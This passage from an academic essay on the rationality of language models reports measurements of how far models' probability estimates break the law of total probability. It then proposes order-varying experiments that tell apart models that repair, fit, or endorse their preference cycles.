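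GPT-OSS-120B repeated its answers so reliably that the conflicts between them could hardly be due to chance. When a model's answers vary more, an experimenter has to separate unstable answers from lasting conflicts. Potash (2026) did this in *Latent Coherence* using the law of total probability, which links an event's overall probability to its probability in each of several possible situations.

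In one problem, several newspapers report on whether a textile plant will close. One of them, the Gazette, may be careful or careless. Given the records in the prompt, the probability that the Gazette is careful is 0.258. The plant has a 0.114 chance of closing if the Gazette is careful and a 0.374 chance if it is careless. The overall chance of closure must be 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307. Potash asked seven models for each of these figures in separate sessions and compared each model's direct answer for the overall chance with the one implied by its other answers.

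Potash measured the gaps for all the models in log-odds. Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 both had an average gap of 0.26, which is about 6.5 percentage points for probabilities near one half. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most coherent, with average gaps of 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points.

Potash then asked some of the questions in three wordings. If a model's direct answer is too high in one wording and too low in another, the gaps largely cancel out when averaged. If it is too high in all three, the model's judgements conflict regardless of wording. After correction for the noise left in an average of three, the persistent gap was 0.28 for Gemini and 0.11 for GLM, and GLM's could have been zero. Averaging GLM's answers across several wordings would therefore remove much of its inconsistency, but Gemini's answers would still conflict.

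Longer reasoning on the same question did not make the answers more coherent, although turning reasoning on raised most models' scores in the ladder tests.

Even if these models were shown their conflicting answers, they would still have to determine which to change. When Gemini's two estimates were far apart, the one calculated from the parts was closer to the truth 64 per cent of the time, compared with only 28 per cent for Claude Haiku 5.5. If Haiku always revised its direct answer to match the parts, it would become coherent but usually less accurate.

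### Repairing, endorsing and fitting

An agent that gives consistent answers after disclosure may have repaired the conflict by working out which attitude to give up, or it may only have treated its earlier answers as fixed and chosen later ones to fit. Language models may be especially prone to the latter, because each answer in a session can make conflicting answers less likely. An agent can also endorse the conflict, meaning it understands the conflict and stands by all its attitudes.

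Varying the order of the questions helps to tell repair from fitting. Suppose that a model, asked in separate sessions, prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. The experimenter then asks all three questions in one session, shows the model its answers, and lets it revise any of them. Suppose also that a model that repairs the cycle would give up its preference for C over A.

| Order of questions | A model that repairs | A model that fits | A model that endorses |
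| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A or B, B or C, C or A | A, B, C | A, B, C | Cycle |
| B or C, C or A, A or B | A, B, C | B, C, A | Cycle |
| C or A, A or B, B or C | A, B, C | C, A, B | Cycle |

Repair and fitting give the same ranking when the questions are in the first order, but different rankings in the other orders, because a model that fits reverses whichever preference comes up last. An experimenter who only counted how often the sessions agreed might miss this, since a model that fits still prefers A to B in two of the three orders, and the same goes for the other pairs.

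The experimenter could also insert an answer the model would not have given, such as a preference for B over A. A model that repairs conflicts should question the inserted answer, while one that merely fits new answers to earlier ones would build on it. As another control, the experimenter could tell the model that its answers conflict when they don't. If it revises them anyway, it is deferring to the experimenter, as some of Nielsen and Rehbeck's online subjects may have done with the reversed rule.

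Sommer and Lombrozo's results suggest that people do more than make their answers fit together. Someone who has said that whales are hairless mammals could stay consistent by denying that all mammals have hair, but many people did not do this. Asking the general question first also raised the share of people whose answers were both consistent and correct from 27 to 39 per cent. Only making answers fit together would not necessarily make them correct.

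An agent that repairs the conflict in every order is treating it as a mistake by its own standards, which supports the evaluator's criticism. How much we can infer about the agent's earlier reasoning depends on what the evaluator disclosed. A person who revises a belief about whales after seeing three familiar statements together probably could have done so earlier. Ines needed the nurse's card, so her revision would show that she rejects the cycle, but not whether she could have found it herself. A model's repair lasts only for the session unless someone stores the result or trains the model on it.

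If the agent endorses the conflict, the evaluator should first check that the agent understands it, for example by asking for an explanation in the agent's own words. The explanation may show that the evaluator described the options badly, as with Maurice, whose cycle would disappear once he mentioned cowardice. An agent that accepts the evaluator's description and still keeps its cycle is not irrational on Gilboa and Schmeidler's definition. Broome would say that the agent violates a requirement of rationality even if it doesn't mind the cycle, but the evaluator can no longer claim that the agent has failed by its own standards.

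The original criticism still largely applies to an agent that only fits its new answers to its earlier ones. The agent still has the dispositions that produced the cycle across sessions, and it has given no sign that it regards any of them as a mistake. If the preference it gives up depends on the order of the comparisons, it may never have had a settled ranking of the three options. If the company that ranks job applicants gives its model a file of earlier rankings, the model may become consistent just by fitting its answers to that file, and the final list could still depend on the order of the comparisons.
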